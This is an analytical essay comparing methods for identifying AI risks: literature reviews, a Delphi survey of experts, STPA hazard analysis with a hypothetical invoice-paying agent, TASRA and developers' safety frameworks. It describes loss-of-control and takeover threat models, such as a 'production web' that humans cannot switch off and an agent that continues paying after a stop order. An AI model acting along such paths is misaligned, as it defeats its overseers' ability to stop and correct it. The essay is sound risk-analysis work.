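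The repository still works as a list of things to consider. A safety team checking whether it has forgotten something needs each risk to appear at least once, and it makes no difference whether the risk appears three times or 150. Treating the list as a ranking is a mistake, and Slattery and colleagues make it somewhat more likely by describing categories with few entries as "underexplored". That is a reasonable description of AI welfare, but a category can also be small because its subject is simple.

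### A review that selected by scale

In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) used a different inclusion rule and looked for literature on systemic risks, which they define as large-scale harms that affect entire societies or economies. They selected 86 of an initial 1,781 documents for analysis and identified 13 categories of risk and 50 sources that contribute to them.

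The categories are control, democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. Loss of control and harm to animals, which are hard to find in the MIT repository, are much easier to find here.

Selecting risks by scale leaves out different harms from selecting them by evidence. A review that selects by scale can include a catastrophe that has never happened, provided somebody has written about it, but it has little room for a serious injury to one person. The chatbot that gave dangerous advice to a fictitious patient would count in this review only as part of a wider pattern. That is sensible for a regulator concerned with whole societies, but a hospital about to install the chatbot would need a different list.

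The review still depends on what people have published. Uuk and colleagues describe their taxonomy as a snapshot of the academic literature and accept that it may miss new risks. The MIT team has the same difficulty, but Uuk and colleagues don't require a risk to have appeared in an earlier taxonomy.

The two reviews are not independent. Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery worked on both, and the MIT repository includes the systemic risk taxonomy as one of its 74 frameworks. The MIT team found AI welfare in only two of those frameworks, the systemic risk taxonomy and the 2016 review. The MIT repository and the systemic risk taxonomy both cover loss of control and AI welfare, which is good evidence that a literature review can include such risks. Because the reviews overlap, it is weaker evidence that another team, with other contacts, would have found them too.

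## Asking 272 experts to rate AI risks

The MIT repository doesn't estimate how likely or severe its 1,725 risks are. Five members of its team later led a study in which 272 specialists who work on AI risk judged both (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*).

Experts can rate dangers that nobody has observed, so their judgement is an obvious remedy for a literature that leans towards documented harms. But the 272 participants weighted a list of 24 categories they were given, which is a different task from writing the list. The categories came from the repository, which drew them from published frameworks.

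### How the three rounds worked

A Delphi study collects expert judgements in several anonymous rounds. Participants rate each item and give reasons, then read what the others wrote and decide whether to change their ratings. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Repeating the ratings helps separate real disagreements from those caused by different readings of a definition.

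Saeri and colleagues ran three survey rounds in September, October and November 2025. After the first, they showed participants charts of everyone's ratings, the anonymised comments, and a language model's summaries of those comments. Participants could then revise their answers in the second round, and the third round repeated the process. One expert revised their scores for competition between AI developers after other participants' comments persuaded them that cutting corners on safety could lead to severe harm. The form was pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, which saved time but also made leaving a rating unchanged the easiest option. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

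Experts needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions to qualify. The team invited 826 people, some of them nominated by colleagues, and 163 completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. The experts worked in 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. Nine worked at frontier AI companies.

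Participants rated severity only for risks they knew about. The ratings covered the five years to September 2030 under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The scale, adapted partly from the CSET framework, covers ten areas of harm, including injury, financial loss, civil rights and privacy. The table shows the thresholds for two of these areas.

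| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | None, but moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion |

An intangible harm, such as the global collapse of democracy, could also count as catastrophic.

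Multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results gives a mean severity. Suppose an expert puts 5% on negligible harm, 10% on minor, 35% on substantial, 30% on severe and 20% on catastrophic. The mean is

(1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.10) + (3 × 0.35) + (4 × 0.30) + (5 × 0.20) = 3.5.

Another expert who splits the points equally between "substantial" and "severe" also gets a mean of 3.5 but gives catastrophe no chance. A ranking by mean severity can therefore differ from a ranking by the chance of catastrophe.

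### What the experts estimated

Under business as usual, the mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These five had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity | Mean probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
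| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The order within the table means little, since the scores are nearly identical and the intervals overlap. The intervals show roughly how much the averages might change with a different group of similar experts, but they don't measure how wrong such experts might be.

The panel gave AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to loss of control, a probability of about 17% under business as usual. This category accounts for about 7% of the repository's entries and under 1% of events in the AI Incident Database. The three percentages measure different things, but the panel took the risk more seriously than one could infer from a count of past incidents.

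With pragmatic mitigations, the probability fell to 9% for AI pursuing its own goals and to 7% for competitive dynamics. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. All 24 risks remained at 5% or more. The team kept its description of the mitigations short to avoid steering the answers, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

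A mean of 21% may be far from what a typical expert would say. If 80 out of 100 experts said 5% and the other 20 said 85%, the mean would be 21%, although nobody gave a figure near it. Saeri and colleagues report that the panel disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe is.

The 18 probabilities also can't simply be combined into the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, because the risks are not independent and the categories overlap. For example, an attack with a biological weapon that an AI system had helped to design could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The team didn't ask for a combined probability and warns readers against inferring a high one.

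### How broad "catastrophic" was

The study's headline figures are alarming partly because it defines catastrophe broadly. Its thresholds include a loss of $100 billion and the death of a million people, which are very different events, and the team accepts that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

Some experts reached the financial threshold for a "catastrophe" by adding up ordinary losses, without any event that people would recognise as a disaster. One treated $100 billion over five years as $20 billion a year and judged that AI-enabled financial scams already exceeded that amount. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the cost would be $100 billion, and that this could happen even in a flourishing society.

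The team had already raised the threshold from $10 billion, because six people who tested the survey thought it was too low and because estimates of current damage exceeded it. The change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level, and one participant asked where to put them.

Experts also had to decide what to compare the harm with. One discussed the kidney-function formula that underestimated disease in some patients, and asked whether to count all the resulting deaths or only those that a realistic alternative would have prevented. A reader, Vasco Grilo, raised a similar problem in response to *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Slattery's (2026) summary of the study. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk and not just AI. He suggested that if they would barely change, AI might simply have become associated with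 dangers that existed anyway. The study has no estimates for a world without AI, so its results can't be used to check this.

Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe more strictly have produced much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite a range of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 for definitions such as 800 million deaths. The panel's figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range. Much of the gap could come from the definitions, since the panel's threshold was only one million deaths or a large financial loss. Measuring how much would require asking both groups the same question.

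The team also states that its results agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is weak support because it allows a tenfold difference, and 2% and 20% would justify very different policies. The platform question the team cites also uses different thresholds, 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion.

### How far to trust the panel

Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts are. Letting them choose which risks to rate may have strengthened this effect, because people often specialise in a problem that worries them. The team acknowledges both possibilities.

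Self-selection also complicates the ranking, since a different group rated each risk. 163 participants claimed expertise in AI's lack of transparency, but only 34 in environmental harm. Environmental harm was one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations. That may be because the danger is hard to reduce, or because its few specialists are more pessimistic than experts in other fields.

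The participants were specialists in AI risk who were not selected for their forecasting record. Earlier research that Saeri and colleagues cite found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people who have predicted other events unusually well. This doesn't show which group is right about AI. Skill at forecasting elections may not transfer to a technology with no close precedent, and a specialist may know of a danger that a generalist has missed.

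The forecasts run to September 2030, so it is too early to score them, but some of the reasoning behind them can be checked sooner. One expert who considered catastrophe quite likely expected that, by 2030, AI models would reliably complete software tasks that take a human engineer 40 to 80 hours. If models reach that point sooner, this expert's estimate of the chance of catastrophe may have been too low, even if experts tend to exaggerate extreme risks. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating the survey as AI changes, which would show whether experts revise their estimates when such predictions prove wrong.

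### Severity and frequency in the literature

The panel's priorities differ from what a count of published frameworks would suggest. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) gives the share of documents in the repository's first version that mentioned each risk. The table shows some of those shares beside the Delphi results.

| Risk | Share of documents, 2024 | Delphi result |
|---|---|---|
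| Unfair discrimination | 63% | Outside the five most severe |
| Loss of privacy | 61% | Outside the five most severe |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 59% | Outside the five most severe |
| Competitive dynamics | 12% | Joint highest mean severity |
| Loss of consensus reality | 12% | Among the top three concerns of 21.6% of experts |
| AI welfare | 2% | Left out of the main figures |

"Loss of consensus reality" means people no longer agree on basic facts because AI has polluted their sources of information. The share for competitive dynamics later rose to 21%, still only a third of the share for discrimination.

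The comparison shows that the number of frameworks naming a risk is a poor substitute for experts' views of its severity. It doesn't show that either measure is correct. Discrimination is common and well documented, which is a good reason to include it in a framework, but it can still rank lower on a scale whose top level is reserved for worldwide oppression.

The comparison also doesn't show that the literature ignores severe risks. According to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, around 40% of the documents covered misinformation, far fewer than covered AI system safety.

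Competitive dynamics may also have scored highly because it causes other harms. One expert listed a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot under this heading, reasoning that competition pushes companies to keep users engaged. Another expert, by contrast, gave AI's lack of transparency a low score because its consequences belonged under other risks. If raters disagree about whether to include a cause's consequences in its score, the ranking partly reflects how they counted harms.

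### Why overreliance ranked 8th and 20th

The team also asked every expert which of the 24 risks concerned them most, allowing up to three choices. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of experts chose them, about twice the 12.5% each risk would have received if experts had picked three at random.

Overreliance on AI ranked 8th as a concern but 20th by severity. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Delphi findings* presents the two rankings in separate charts, so a reader who sees only one could form quite a different view of the risk from a reader who sees only the other.

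The difference may arise because the whole panel voted on concerns but only people with relevant expertise rated severity. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that experts worried about things the severity scale didn't capture. One participant feared a slow loss of human judgement that would be very hard to reverse once institutions depended on AI. None of the ten areas of harm covers lost skills or weakened judgement, so an expert could record this harm only through its effects, such as deaths or lost money.

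The vote also has a weakness, because its results depend on how the list divides a subject. Disinformation and influence at scale received 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality 21.6%. If the list had combined them, their joint share would have been between 22.1%, if everyone who chose the second also chose the first, and 43.7%, if nobody chose both. The combined item could easily have overtaken weapons and cyberattacks without any expert changing their mind.

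### Rating AI welfare on a human scale

The team left the AI welfare results out of its main figures because the risk fit the scale so poorly. None of the ten areas of harm covers harm to an AI system. The team told participants to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about this instruction more than any view of the risk.

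The questions about who was vulnerable had the same problem, because all seven types of actor were people or organisations. When asked who was responsible for dealing with the risk, some experts thought about harm to AI systems and others about harm to humans.

The experts' written comments on AI welfare differed so widely that an average rating would have meant little. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that there was no risk, but added that if AI systems could suffer, their total suffering might quickly exceed that of all factory farming. Another thought current systems were very probably incapable of welfare and expected harm from people who wrongly believed otherwise. A third listed the neglect of AI welfare among their three greatest concerns.

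Saeri and colleagues warn that the low ratings don't mean experts considered the risk unimportant, and they publish the data in a supplement. This was a sensible way to handle a failed question, but they were not fully consistent, because their headline claim that all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe includes AI welfare.

Reviewers had found AI welfare in the literature and given it a category, and 48 participants claimed expertise in it. It dropped out only when the results were reported, because the scale was designed for harm to people and institutions. The team notes that the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

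### Weighting a list and writing one

In this study, the experts' ratings changed the emphasis among the 24 categories but could not change which risks were included. Ratings can move a listed risk from the bottom of a ranking to the top, but an unlisted risk gets no rating, and readers may take its absence to mean that no expert was worried about it.

Saeri and colleagues chose the repository's categories partly because, they write, the list was designed to be "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive". But Slattery and colleagues, who built the list, state that some risks span several domains, and Saeri and colleagues admit that not every catastrophic scenario fits the categories.

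The study doesn't report asking participants what was missing. The team invited comments as explanations of ratings, so they give only indirect evidence of gaps. One expert wanted to add a type of actor for people who are refused a loan or a job because of a biased system. The list arguably already covered them under "affected stakeholder", so that label may have been unclear.

In the comments on loss of control, one expert feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting AI agents and be unable to switch them off because society depended on them. The expert had to combine two categories, loss of human agency and multi-agent risks, to describe this. Another was less worried about a single powerful system than about many systems that coordinate faster than humans can intervene. Both experts described dangers that the list splits across categories. Only a selection of the comments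 was published, so it is unclear how many other experts thought the same.

The panel was not fully independent of the literature either. Many of the study's co-authors also took part as experts. The co-authors include Ze Shen Chin, Eli Sherman and Scott McLean, whose frameworks the repository had already collected. Like the experts who advised the repository, they may have overlooked what those frameworks left out.

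### Starting with an open question

A Delphi study can begin with an open round instead of a prepared list. The organisers ask a question such as "What serious harms could AI systems cause by 2030?" and each expert answers in their own words. The organisers then merge the answers into a draft list and return it to the panel, which can add to it, object to the wording and start rating the items.

Asking experts to name missing risks makes better use of rare knowledge than averaging their estimates, because one person is enough to put a risk on the list. Suppose that 2% of experts know about a neglected danger and would mention it if asked. A random panel of 30 would include at least one of them about 45% of the time, and a panel of 272 would do so more than 99% of the time. Averaging would obscure what those few experts know. If 2% of a panel were certain of a catastrophe and everyone else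 gave it no chance, the mean estimate would be 2%, lower than for any risk in the Delphi study.

In one case, experts changed the repository's list before anyone rated it. Slattery's team separated dangerous capabilities from misaligned goals only after co-authors gave feedback on a draft. Commenting on a draft gave them less freedom than writing a list from scratch, but the split still had a large effect. It allowed the Delphi panel to rate dangerous capabilities separately, and they received the highest probability of catastrophe in the table of most severe risks.

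An open round has biases too. Experts tend to remember what they have recently read, and a panel recruited through one team's contacts may overlook the same risks as that team. The organisers also have to merge hundreds of answers, so a danger that one person mentions can be lost in a broader category, just as it can when reviewers code papers. Publishing the original answers beside the merged list would let outsiders check for this.

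## Deriving risks from how a system could fail or be misused

Threat modelling is a more systematic way to find missing risks than asking experts, who can name only what comes to mind. An analyst starts with a particular system, actor or failure and works out step by step how it could lead to a particular harm. Some researchers use the term only for cases with an attacker. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call the wider activity risk modelling. Engineers have long practised a version called hazard analysis, which deals mostly with accidents.

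Analysts can use any of these methods to decide which risks a taxonomy includes. They include a risk if a credible causal path leads to it, even if it has never happened. Loss of control can therefore be included without an incident report or a cluster of published papers, provided that an analyst thinks to trace a path to it and readers find that path credible.

### The four steps of STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook*, is a hazard analysis method from aviation and other high-risk industries. Older methods, such as fault tree analysis, trace an accident back to the parts that failed. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, because an accident can also happen when every part does what its designers intended.

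Analysts first choose the losses they want to prevent. A loss can involve anything that stakeholders value, from a human life to a company's reputation. They then list the hazards. STPA uses "hazard" more narrowly than usual, to mean a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. For example, a release of radioactive material from a power station is a hazard even if the wind carries the material away from people.

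In the second step, they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back to each controller. Third, they take every command in the diagram and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

- the controller doesn't give the command when it should;
- it gives the command when it shouldn't;
- it gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order;
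- it stops too soon or carries on too long.

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, uses the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold for landing, producing a false signal that it has touched down. The computer follows its instructions and switches off the thrusters while the craft is still in the air, so the craft crashes.

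*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI system, too, can create a hazard while operating exactly as its developers trained it to.

Analysts can begin before the design is settled, which Leveson and Thomas consider the most efficient time to do the analysis. They therefore don't need past incidents to work from.

### A hypothetical agent that pays invoices

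Suppose a small wholesaler gives an AI agent access to its bank account. The agent reads suppliers' invoices, checks them against orders and pays them. A finance manager approves any payment above a set limit and can order the agent to stop.

The wholesaler could identify the losses using a procedure that Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied to a calendar agent in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. They listed what each affected person values and derived a loss from each value. The agent's user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. In their example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. A list of past attacks would not have helped identify this risk, because nobody attacked the system.

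For the payment agent, the same procedure might give four losses:

- L1: the company loses money;
- L2: a supplier goes short because a payment is late;
- L3: private details of suppliers or staff leak;
- L4: the manager loses control of the company's account.

The second loss appears only because the analyst counted suppliers as stakeholders.

Four hazards could lead to these losses:

- H1: money leaves the account when the company doesn't owe it (L1);
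- H2: a valid invoice is still unpaid after its due date (L2);
- H3: a payment message contains details that its recipient has no right to see (L3);
- H4: payments continue after the manager has ordered a stop (L1 and L4).

"The model misreads an invoice" isn't on the list because it is a cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes this early makes other causes easy to overlook.

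The table applies the third step to two commands, the agent's order to the bank and the manager's order to the agent.

| How the command goes wrong | The agent orders a payment | The manager orders a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A valid invoice goes unpaid (H2) | The agent keeps paying false invoices (H1) |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The agent pays the same invoice twice (H1) | One suspect invoice holds up every supplier's money (H2) |
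| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays for goods that never arrive (H1) | The money has already gone (H1) |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Monthly payments outlast the contract (H1) | The manager lifts the stop before finding the fault (H1) |

The fourth step identifies the causes. For example, the agent might pay twice because the bank's confirmation arrives late and the agent treats the first payment as failed. Like the spacecraft, the agent would be responding correctly to wrong information.

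H4 doesn't appear in the table because the manager's command is the right one. Leveson and Thomas also ask why a safe command might have no effect. Here, the agent might stop at once while the bank still carries out payments that the agent scheduled last week. The agent, the bank and the manager would all have acted correctly, but nobody would control the account for a day or two. This very small loss of control doesn't require an AI system with goals of its own.

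Two more scenarios involve no wrong payment at first. In one, the manager receives so many approval requests that approving them becomes a habit, which Doshi and colleagues mention as a general problem with frequent confirmations. In the other, the agent's supplier updates the underlying model so that it can negotiate prices with other companies, but the wholesaler keeps the limits it wrote for a system that only paid bills.

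### What an incident review would lack

The incident study by Li and colleagues counted only observed harms. The table shows how a review with similar rules would probably treat the categories from the payment example.

| Category from the analysis | Would an incident review have it? |
|---|---|
| Money lost through false or duplicate payments | Yes, as loss of money |
| Leaks of private details | Yes, under privacy |
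| Harm to suppliers when the agent fails to pay | Perhaps, if a supplier learned that an AI system was responsible |
| Payments that continue after a stop order | Probably not, unless the loss was large enough to report |
| Human approval that has become a formality | No, because nobody has lost anything yet |
| Safeguards that an update has made inadequate | No, for the same reason |

The last two categories describe conditions that could last for months before any harm occurred. They are also the cheapest for a company to correct, which is the best argument for including them. Once money has gone missing, an incident report might record only the loss and the immediate error.

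Incident reviews have the advantage that they can reveal harm to people nobody thought to consider. For example, an analyst studying a writing assistant could have predicted the flood of machine-written stories in Li and colleagues' study only by counting magazine editors as stakeholders.

### Where the losses come from

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for tracing losses back to their causes. It provides much less guidance on choosing the losses, so two careful teams can produce very different taxonomies.

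Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin injector, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. The losses they considered included death and injury, but also loss of privacy, creativity, diversity and accessibility. They also added a class of causes that traditional STPA doesn't usually consider, in which a system's capabilities change after its safeguards are designed, as with the wholesaler's updated model.

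Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They began with six losses the company would want to avoid and concentrated on the two most relevant to loss of control: loss of proprietary information, and loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. One of the eight hazards they list is that the safeguards don't match what the model can do.

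Both teams used the same method, although creativity and control of a codebase have little in common. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly find different hazards. They also note that taking the developer's point of view appears to understate the stakes, because a theft of company secrets could be a much greater loss to society than to the company if it let a dangerous system spread.

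STPA also depends partly on the literature. Rismani and colleagues found existing taxonomies a more suitable source of losses for AI than the traditional safety categories, and they cite the scoping review by Shelby and colleagues as one such taxonomy. An analyst who took losses only from that review could find new causes of discrimination or lost privacy, but would have no reason to look for causes of a loss of control. Rismani and colleagues also recommend consulting affected communities and industry regulations, which should reduce this problem.

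There is still little evidence that STPA works for AI. Rismani and colleagues checked the hazards they identified against the literature and with specialists. These checks are a reasonable test of plausibility, but they favour hazards that people already recognise. Nobody has yet followed the three systems to see which harms the analysis missed.

### Dividing risks by accountability and intent

A taxonomy can also start from a question with a limited number of answers. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) begin with harm to a whole society and ask who was responsible and what they intended. Each answer leads either to a type of risk or to another question.

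| Type | Who created the AI, and what they expected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is accountable | Trading algorithms from many firms cause a market crash |
| Bigger than expected | One group, which expected no major impact | People put a research prototype to an unexpected use |
| Worse than expected | One group, which expected a major impact but no serious harm | A popular product solves a problem only for its users |
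| Willful indifference | One group, which expected harm as a side effect | A company pursues profit and spreads misinformation |
| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals who intended harm | Terrorists build a harmful system |
| State weaponisation | A state that intended harm | A government uses AI in a civil war |

The logic comes from fault trees. If the answers to each question cover every possibility, so do the resulting types. Critch and Russell criticise Roman Yampolskiy's earlier taxonomy for assuming that an AI system's creators share an intention, which leaves no obvious place for harms that arise when many companies' systems interact. The MIT team later built its classification of causes from Yampolskiy's taxonomy.

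They illustrate that gap with a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, and the software gradually takes over the managers' jobs. Firms that keep people in charge are slower and more expensive, so they fail or automate. The automated firms increasingly trade with one another, until mining, construction, transport and manufacturing form a loop that needs no human input. By the time people agree that the loop is using up land and water they need, they depend on it too much to switch it off. No company intends this, and for years most people's lives improve.

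This risk would be hard to derive from past events through a literature review. The closest precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms briefly wiped about $1 trillion off American shares. Humans reversed most of the damage, but they might not be able to next time.

Critch and Russell acknowledge that a taxonomy can be exhaustive and useless. Dividing risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would cover every case but be uninformative. Their own six types are more useful because each suggests a different person to hold responsible. But even a complete set of categories doesn't identify every specific risk. "Worse than expected" covers every unpleasant surprise without naming any. The taxonomy also excludes harm to one person, unless it happens to enough people to count as societal.

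Risks derived this way can still enter a literature review later. Slattery and colleagues found *TASRA* through their database search, and it was one of the first 43 documents in the MIT repository.

### Starting from what a system can do

STPA works backwards from losses. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts with the system instead, and adapts a method that the nuclear and aerospace industries use to estimate the chance of rare accidents.

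Their assessors examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do). They look for hazards each could create, then trace paths to harm forwards from the system and backwards from possible effects on society. For the payment agent, the assessors might consider its skill at planning, its knowledge of accounting and its access to a bank account. They could then ask what would change if it also had permission to borrow money, a question the wholesaler's list of losses might not prompt.

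The assessors assign each path a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. A software tool combines the results into a report card. The bands can span as much as a factor of ten, because there is too little history to support narrower ones.

This method should depend less on which harms people have already suffered, since a new capability appears on the list as soon as somebody has built or described it. Its weakness is that an assessor can examine only the capabilities that developers have noticed, and some may appear only after people start using the system.

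Chin describes six catastrophic risks with a simpler sequence of hazard, event and consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that can do many kinds of work. Companies adopt it widely, it displaces workers, and people who can no longer earn a living lose their influence over what happens to them. Chin also gives each risk a historical analogue, such as the 1973 coup in Chile for sudden loss of control. In that coup, the armed forces overthrew an elected government that could do little to prevent it.

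An analogue makes a path easier to believe, but the Chilean coup is weak evidence about AI because humans planned and carried out every step. The path for sudden loss of control, which follows a published work of fiction, is the least developed of the six. Chin observes that people who argue for this risk typically don't explain how a catastrophe would physically happen. They argue instead that a superintelligent system would probably seek power whatever its goals were. A strict requirement for a credible path might therefore exclude sudden loss of control, the most discussed catastrophe in AI safety.

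Chin's paths also start with risks selected from the literature. All six are commonly discussed, so the method explains how familiar risks could unfold and doesn't search for new ones. Chin acknowledges that the paper covers only some risks, with one scenario for each, and assigns no probabilities.

### The EU Code's named risks and open search

The EU uses this kind of reasoning in its approach to the most advanced models. Companies can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the relevant duties in the EU AI Act. According to Chin, the code lists four systemic risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

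Signatories also have to look for other risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they compile a list from several broad types, including risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. To help them choose, the Code describes typical features of systemic risks, such as depending on advanced capabilities, spreading quickly or being hard to reverse. Signatories then model how each risk could arise. As CSET describes the process, they estimate the risk's likelihood and severity, decide whether it is acceptable, reduce it if it isn't, and repeat.

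This process doesn't require a record of past harm, so the Code includes loss of control by design. It is less clear whether the Code covers discrimination. Its list of risk types includes fundamental rights, which gives companies a reason to consider discrimination. But a company might argue that the risk doesn't depend on advanced capabilities, because even a fairly simple program can reject job applicants unfairly. The open search could therefore add a great deal to the four named risks or almost nothing, depending on how seriously companies do it and how closely regulators check.

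### What twelve developers put in their frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 developers, which are the companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. It uses 65 criteria, based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The median score on risk identification was 16%. OpenAI scored highest, at 32%, and Cohere, Naver and Microsoft scored lowest, at 7%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 47%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with methods already in use.

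| Part of risk identification | Result |
|---|---|
| Known risks | Nine of the 12 companies monitored two to four areas |
| Reasons for leaving risks out | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% |
| Search for unknown types of risk | Every company scored between 0% and 10% |
| Modelling of paths to harm | Meta scored 41%, xAI 31% and the rest 4% to 29% |
| Published probability or severity scores for those paths | None |

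The areas were mostly cyber offence, CBRN weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Meta's framework comes closest to using threat modelling as a method, because it starts from catastrophic outcomes and describes scenarios that could lead to each.

Cohere excluded risks from AI autonomy because it considered studies of them too limited in method, often without clear threat models or well-developed tests. Literature reviews are usually criticised for the same preference for risks with established evidence, but the purpose of Cohere's document is to anticipate catastrophes. Cohere has a point about the research, as the weak path for sudden loss of control shows, but the lack of good threat models is also a reason for a developer to build some.

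The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more in private than it publishes or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework described a process, without judging whether the process was good. They work at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third overall. The scores are also dated. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that they had assessed.

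### The opposite omission

The main areas in these frameworks don't include discrimination or loss of dignity, although discrimination is among the best-documented harms of AI. An analyst who starts from catastrophe can overlook everyday injustice, and more evidence won't help if the analyst never starts from that loss. Literature reviews, by contrast, can miss a catastrophe because nobody has recorded it.

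The selection rules make this omission likely. OpenAI and Meta both published criteria for including a risk, among them that it should be severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. Unfair hiring existed long before AI and usually harms people one at a time over many years, so it would arguably fail the last two tests however many people it affected. The companies don't explain which test each excluded risk failed.

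Scoring the frameworks doesn't correct the problem. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers cover four areas: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, manipulation, and AI that does machine learning research. Only Google DeepMind covered all four, and another developer could do the same without mentioning discrimination.

The focus of these documents is defensible, because companies wrote them to deal with catastrophic risks and may handle bias and privacy under other policies. The same defence applies to the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They said so and pointed to other bodies that assess the broader concerns.

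The defence fails when readers treat a framework as a complete account of a company's risks. That is becoming easier because laws in California and the EU now refer to these frameworks.

Threat modelling can cover the omitted harms. Rismani and colleagues traced paths to lost privacy and diversity with the same four steps that Carlucci and colleagues used for loss of control. A developer could quickly add loss of dignity to its first list, and would then have to trace what might cause it.

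### Coherent paths and probable ones

A scenario can make sense and still be unlikely. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Each added detail makes the scenario more vivid but less probable, so readers may find the least likely version the most convincing.

A harm can be fairly likely even if each path to it is unlikely, because there may be many paths. If 20 independent paths each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. An analyst who rejected each path as too unlikely would miss a substantial risk. A taxonomy can reasonably include a harm whose individual paths all look unlikely, provided somebody has tried to estimate their combined probability.

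Touzet and colleagues argue for combining scenarios with estimates of likelihood and severity. People need the estimates to choose between precautions, but estimates made without scenarios can miss important paths to harm.

In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divided a cyberattack into steps and asked security experts about one of them, creating malicious software. They assumed that a criminal group had a 25% chance of success without AI. The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest problems in a standard test.

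Dividing the attack into steps let the researchers connect a test score to something that matters outside the laboratory, but the experts' estimates still differed widely. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded answers from two people who had misunderstood the question. The estimates also cover only one step, so they don't give the chance that the whole attack would succeed.

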